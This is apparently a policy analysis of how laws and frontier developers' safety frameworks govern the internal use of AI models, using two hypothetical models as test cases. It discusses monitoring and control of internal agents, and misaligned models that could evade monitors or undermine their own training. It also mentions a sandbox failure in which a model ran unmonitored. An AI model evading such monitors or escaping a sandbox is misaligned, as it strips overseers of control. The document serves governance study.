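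The guide's standard for "safe" is more doubtful. A company would have to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This makes sense for help with weapons, since an attacker can use a public model anyway. It works poorly for sabotage, because no public model has free access to the developer's training systems. The standard also loosens each time someone releases a more dangerous public model.

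*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, from April 2026, proposes a list of questions in four categories instead of a full argument:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models compare with public ones, including on research benchmarks.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how independently, and how much of their work people check.
- **Safety mitigations:** which monitors and limits apply, and how the company has tested them.
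- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what happens after a worrying incident.

Four answers would come first because outsiders would learn a lot from them with little burden on the company. They cover which behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, where internal models are well ahead of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The question about expert review is probably the best in either proposal. A regulator can compare the share from one quarter to the next, and a steep fall would show that people were losing track of how the company builds its models, even if every test result still looked good.

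Some answers would be risky to publish. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might hurry to do the same. The proposal would therefore give regulators the details but publish only a summary.

Neither design solves the problem of checking what a company writes. The disclosure paper argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic when readers have no access to the model and California caps the fine at $1 million. The paper points to a better remedy in METR's first assessment of internal risk across companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

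### Carrying out the laws

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 10 November 2026) defends SB 53 as a way of producing evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and then checks their claims. The state could fix bad rules in place by acting too early or leave people exposed by acting too late.

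This is a fair defence of a first law, but for internal use California relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or question staff about a summary. The office's best source of information may be whistleblowers, whom the law protects if they are employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Most engineers who work with internal agents daily don't fit that description, and legislators removed protection for contractors from the bill.

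Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also expect early decisions, such as how detailed a framework has to be, to shape the state's approach for years. This last point matters most for internal use, because if the state accepts OpenAI's "in some cases" without comment, other companies will have little reason to be more precise. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office may well hear the report's advice.

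AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois's law with those of California and New York, but Illinois goes further on verification. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, Morrison Foerster reported in July.

No fine over an internal-use plan or summary appears to have become public by early December 2026. New York's law isn't yet in force. The EU AI Office's enforcement powers began in 2026 for new models and begin in 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The closest case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Even if the break-in was not a reportable incident, SB 53 lets the attorney general act when a company fails to follow its own framework. In its framework, OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections by default and continuously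 monitors the environments. In July, a sandbox failed and no monitor was running on the model. OpenAI could answer that a default is not a guarantee, or that its framework doesn't cover a model under test.

California may soon rely less on what companies choose to promise. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, after the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out next steps towards "mandatory safety standards". If those standards set minimum safeguards for internal use, a company could no longer comply just by keeping to a weak plan. The standards would need their own definition of internal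 use, though, because a standard that applied when a developer "deploys" a model, in SB 53's sense, would again begin at release.

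## Two models run through the competing designs

A developer can bring internal use under its safety framework in two main ways. It can extend its existing levels, so that the thresholds and safeguards it wrote for release also cover use by its own staff and agents, or it can add an internal tier with its own threshold and safeguards. Two hypothetical models lead to very different results under these designs.

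Model A crosses its developer's threshold for biological weapons but hardly helps with research. It raises the company's pace of AI progress to 1.1 times what it would be without AI. Model B crosses no misuse threshold and raises the pace to 2.2 times the same baseline. In both cases, training ends on day 0, staff and agents start using the model that day, and the company releases it on day 90.

By then, the company with Model A has made 99 days' worth of normal progress, and the company with Model B has made 198. If algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour and contributes half of overall progress, Model A makes researchers about 1.4 times as productive and Model B nearly 12 times. Model A is most dangerous in the hands of a malicious customer, while Model B is most dangerous if it is misaligned, because it does so much of the work on its successor.

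### What each design would require

The separate tier in this comparison starts at an acceleration of 1.5. That is roughly the overall effect of doubling the pace of algorithmic progress, the example in Google DeepMind's first framework. The tier requires alignment tests, monitoring of agents, limits on their permissions and an approved safety argument before staff and agents can use a model widely.

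The other four designs are the external standard applied when training ends, Google DeepMind's current rule, OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and the duty in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to report on internal models.

| Design | Model A | Model B | Where the wording is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| External standard when training ends | Security, refusals and filters from day 0 | From day 0, whatever the developer requires for release, which may be only security | When training ends; whether the standard covers research ability |
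| Google DeepMind | Security once Google finds that the model has crossed the threshold; misuse safeguards and a safety case by day 90 | Level 3 security, and a safety case before high-risk internal use, once Google finds that progress has sped up | "Substantially"; "high-risk" |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Security during development; misuse safeguards by day 90 | Probably High, so security during development | Whether the general rule on High models adds internal safeguards; what counts as a superhuman research agent |
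| Anthropic, reporting rule | No analysis before release | A public analysis within 30 days of finding that the risk is significantly greater than before; staff can keep using the model | "Significantly"; when Anthropic has to decide |
| Separate tier at 1.5 | Nothing | Tests, monitoring, limited permissions and an approved argument from day 0 | How to measure 1.5 before anyone has used the model |

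Under the external standard, a company with Google's rules would need a safety case for Model B by day 0, while a company with OpenAI's rules would need no specific safeguards.

Google's rule might not require a safety case for Model B on day 0, because the acceleration level depends on what a model has already done. The lighter duties for stealth and situational awareness might apply sooner.

Under OpenAI's framework, Model B is well short of the numerical indicator for Critical. If a generation of models used to take 12 months, the company with Model B would need about five and a half months (12/2.2), while the Critical indicator is 2.4 months (12/5). Model B could still be Critical if OpenAI judged it to be a superhuman research agent. OpenAI's separate policy of November 2026 would require alignment tests before internal deployment of either model, and monitoring wherever staff or agents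 use either one with tools.

Anthropic's 30-day deadline guarantees a public analysis of Model B before release only if the company decides by day 60 that the model poses significantly greater risks. Model A's biological ability wouldn't trigger the duty to publish, which concerns misalignment and automated research.

### Extending the existing levels

The main attraction of extending existing levels is that the company has already done most of the work by choosing the thresholds, building the tests and agreeing who makes the decision. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group could read the same kind of Capabilities Report three months earlier. A regulator could also check compliance fairly easily, since the company would have one list of requirements and one new date.

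For Model A, much of the downside would be delay. If the filters take six weeks to finish after training ends, the company can't use Model A in the meantime, and its previous model gave no acceleration, it loses about four days' worth of progress (42 × 0.1). The company can tolerate that loss but gets little in return, since filters on internal use mainly help against intruders with stolen accounts. That protection is a reason to switch the filters on once they are ready, but it hardly justifies keeping everyone from the model until then.

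A company that extends only its misuse thresholds can also fail to protect itself from Model B. The model could run thousands of agents with access to training code, and the company would still comply fully with its framework if it found that the model can't help a novice make a weapon.

Real models are rarely this one-sided. A model good enough to do most of a company's research will often be good at hacking or biology too, so an extended misuse threshold may well apply to it. For example, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity before a later version reached High in self-improvement. Extending misuse thresholds would therefore miss fewer models than this comparison suggests. It could still apply the wrong safeguards to them, because a biological threshold leads to filters for biology, whatever else the model can do.

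### Drawing a boundary at 1.5

A separate tier avoids this problem because the company can choose the tier's safeguards to suit agents with privileged access. The tier can also cover a model that nobody plans to release. Model A's users would face no new rules, and safety staff could spend their time on Model B.

But the company has to find out which side of 1.5 each model is on. METR's estimates for Anthropic ran from 55% to 145% of its overall figure of about two. With the same relative uncertainty, estimates would run from about 0.6 to 1.6 for Model A and from about 1.2 to 3.2 for Model B, so both ranges include 1.5. The burden of proof therefore matters at least as much as the threshold, because a company that applied the tier whenever it couldn't rule out an acceleration of 1.5 would cover both models, while one that waited until it was sure would cover neither.

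The stricter reading seems better because wrongly exempting Model B is a much worse mistake than wrongly covering Model A. If Model B is exempted, a possibly misaligned model does more than three months' worth of extra research with only the ordinary safeguards. Covering Model A unnecessarily means the company monitors some agents it could have left alone and writes an argument it didn't need.

The company would also have a strong reason to argue about the boundary. In a six-week delay, it would lose at most about four days' worth of progress with Model A, but up to 50 days' worth with Model B (42 × 1.2). Managers would therefore most like to exempt the model for which the tier is most necessary. Whoever decides whether a model has crossed the boundary should not be responsible for the research schedule.

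A company could exempt Model B by changing the baseline. If the previous model had already raised the pace to 1.9, the company could say that Model B adds only 16% (2.2/1.9), far below the threshold. Repeated over several generations, this argument would let a company automate nearly all its research without any model crossing 1.5. The tier should therefore use the total acceleration compared with working without AI, and apply to every model that does a substantial share of the research. This would also address a problem in Anthropic's November decision, which concerned the company's overall progress and not a particular model.

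Finally, if the company needs several months of results to be certain of the acceleration, it will have released Model B before the tier applies.

### Designs that combine the two

A developer can keep one set of thresholds and list the safeguards for internal and external use separately. For biological weapons, the internal list might include securing the weights, keeping logs, and restricting the helpful-only version to named staff. The external list would add refusals, filters and identity checks. For research ability, the internal list would contain the safeguards of the separate tier. Before release, the developer would update its safety argument to cover customers' use.

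Staff could then start using Model A on day 0 while engineers spent up to 90 days building its filters. Model B's agents could not access training code until the company approved the argument. Both lists would use the same tests and decision-makers. OpenAI already does something similar for High cybersecurity models.

METR's (2025) example framework combines the two differently. One set of rules covers models that a company develops, sells or uses, but the company writes separate risk reports on internal use. This makes it harder to overlook a model that has no release date.

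Separate lists would give a company with five thresholds ten sets of safeguards to maintain, and it might neglect the internal ones because no customer sees them. The company would also still need a way to recognise Model B. If the research threshold is too high or too hard to measure, the company will never apply the right list.

Earlier triggers with less demanding safeguards could help with that, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that they may be sensible. A trigger could be something a company can measure before staff start work, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete alone. It could also be something the company can look up, such as whether an agent has permission to change training code. When a trigger was crossed, the company would add monitoring and logs. It would still require a full safety argument at an acceleration of 1.5, or once it could no longer rule that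 out.

Model B would certainly cross a light trigger based on task length, and Model A probably would too. By late 2026 almost any frontier model might cross it, so the trigger would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. That would matter if crossing it led to long delays. But if the light duties are no more burdensome than OpenAI's monitoring or Anthropic's one-day review, covering Model A unnecessarily is worth it to avoid missing Model B.

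The light duties risk becoming the only ones. A company could point to its monitors whenever it was asked for the full argument, yet monitoring is least reliable for a model that can recognise and evade it. The framework should therefore state in advance what evidence would move a model from the light duties to the full ones, such as an agent getting past a monitor in a control test.

### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon

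None of the four other large developers compared here has a separate internal tier. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, 7 April 2026) is a hybrid. xAI (2026) applies one general test to development, sale and use, so its framework is an extension of its existing rules. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) could also be an extension, depending on what "deployment" means. Amazon attaches its safeguards against dangerous use to public release.

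| Company | Threshold for AI research | Model A before release | Model B before release | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Work of a senior research engineer, or substantially faster AI progress | Security; refusals probably not required | Safeguards before internal deployment, if tests place it at High | Hybrid |
| Microsoft | Full automation at a fraction of human cost; a lower level for several days' autonomous work | Stronger security; other safeguards unclear | The same | Extension, if "deployment" includes internal use |
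| xAI | None of its own | Use only if the risk is acceptable | The same | Extension |
| Amazon | Full automation | Security | Nothing specific | Duties at release |

#### Meta

At the end of 2025, METR listed only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as threats covered by Meta's policy. The new version adds loss of control and defines "deployment" to include models that only Meta's staff can use. Meta says it treats the threats differently because it expects cyber and biological disasters to come more often from attackers using a released model, while loss of control is about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind.

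Meta may deploy a model at its High threshold only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's numerical criteria for biology apply to external deployment. On one test, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers try to get round its safeguards. Staff could therefore probably use Model A without those refusals, but this is uncertain because the general rule for High models has no exception for internal deployment. If internal use of Model A could itself contribute meaningfully to an attack, Meta would class the model as Critical and require safeguards during development.

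For Model B, Meta would first use simple tests, such as whether the model can consistently do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. If it can, Meta would test it on harder tasks, including those of a senior research engineer at the company. This is a good way to identify Model B because Meta could finish the tests before anyone relied on the model. If the model would substantially contribute to loss of control, Meta would then analyze it further, including with a safety case, to determine whether it is High or Critical.

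Meta also defines substantial acceleration more precisely than Google does. In several fields, such as mathematics and science, a model would have to saturate new benchmarks within six months of their publication. This would have to happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks published in each field within an 18-month period.

If benchmarks normally lasted a year, a company working at Model B's pace would saturate them in about five and a half months and meet the definition. If they normally lasted 18 months, the company would take about eight months and not meet the definition, even though its research had sped up by the same factor. The result depends on how hard the benchmarks are, and the evidence could take more than a year to accumulate. Meta's tests of research tasks are the more useful trigger.

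Two details weaken Meta's rules for internal use. When Meta assesses hacking ability for internal deployment, it tests only the base model, whereas for its products it also tests the model with additional tools and software. Staff may well have better tools than customers, so the internal assessment should be the more thorough one. The second weakness is that a model that passes the simple tests for loss of control needs to score only 40% on MASK, an honesty test, and no more than 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. Meta describes these limits as examples and may revise them, but they are too loose to justify giving an agent access to training code.

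Meta regularly assesses the catastrophic risks of internal use and sends a summary to the authorities "as appropriate". When Meta releases a model, it publishes a report that includes evidence from earlier internal use. If a model stays inside the company, Meta decides whether to publish anything about it.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft is unusually clear about when it runs its first round of tests. It checks a model for signs of dangerous abilities during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment, and at least every six months. If the checks work, the company would know on day 0 that both hypothetical models needed a closer look.

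Under Microsoft's framework, Model A would be High or Critical for biological weapons, depending on how much it helps an unskilled person. Model B would probably be High for autonomy, which covers a range of tasks worth several days of human work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level. For both models, Microsoft strengthens its security and requires further review and safeguards "prior to deployment". The framework doesn't define deployment or treat internal use separately. If deployment includes internal use, Microsoft has to complete the review and safeguards for Model B before staff use it, without needing to calculate its acceleration. If deployment means release, Microsoft doesn't have to complete them until three months later.

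Microsoft's examples of safeguards support the second reading. They include refusals, documentation, monitoring for abuse under the company's product terms, and release in stages to trusted users. Most of these protect against misuse by customers, and none is designed for an agent that is changing its developer's own code. Microsoft has added loss of control to the risks it tracks but is still working out how to test for it and how much risk to accept. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, so it could in principle stop internal use of Model B.

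#### xAI

xAI (2025), which had earlier reported no formal rules on internal deployment, updated its framework on 30 December and included one sentence on the subject. According to that sentence, it reviewed risks such as evasion of oversight before "extensive rollout" inside the company. The sentence is missing from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026.

The newer version replaces it with a broader rule. xAI will develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Companies make almost the same promise under the EU's code of practice. As written, the rule covers both hypothetical models from day 0. But xAI says it carries out the relevant evaluations before "wider deployment" and makes them a condition of public release, so it is unclear whether it must finish them before its own staff start using a model.

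xAI may also run a smaller evaluation if a model's use or its integration into the company's systems materially increases the risk. This would be a sensible way to catch a coding assistant that gradually takes over experiments. Unfortunately, xAI only says that it "may" do so, and its compulsory full assessment takes place at least once a year. The whole 90 days of Model B's internal use could fall between two assessments.

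xAI's framework has no threshold for AI research, so the company would have to recognise Model B as a loss-of-control risk. The December version said xAI might publish the share of its code that models write and a survey of its employees. Neither measures acceleration, but a rising share of code could have served as a light trigger for closer monitoring. The June version mentions neither. It also omits two numerical limits from December, which required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK.

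#### Amazon

Amazon's framework is the closest to the original design, which centers on release. Amazon tests models during training as well as before deployment. When one crosses a threshold, the company adds security, and it won't deploy the model publicly without appropriate safeguards. Model A would therefore have secure weights while it is inside the company, and it would have filters by day 90.

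Model B would trigger no specific safeguards under Amazon's research threshold, which requires a model to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Model B falls short because people still direct the work, even though it more than doubles the pace of progress.

As part of its ordinary security, Amazon watches for unusual access by employees, limits permissions to what each job needs, and requires a second person's approval for some sensitive operations. These controls would make it harder for an employee to steal Model A. They would be less effective against Model B if its agents worked under the accounts of engineers who already had permission to change the training code, because the agents' access would look normal.
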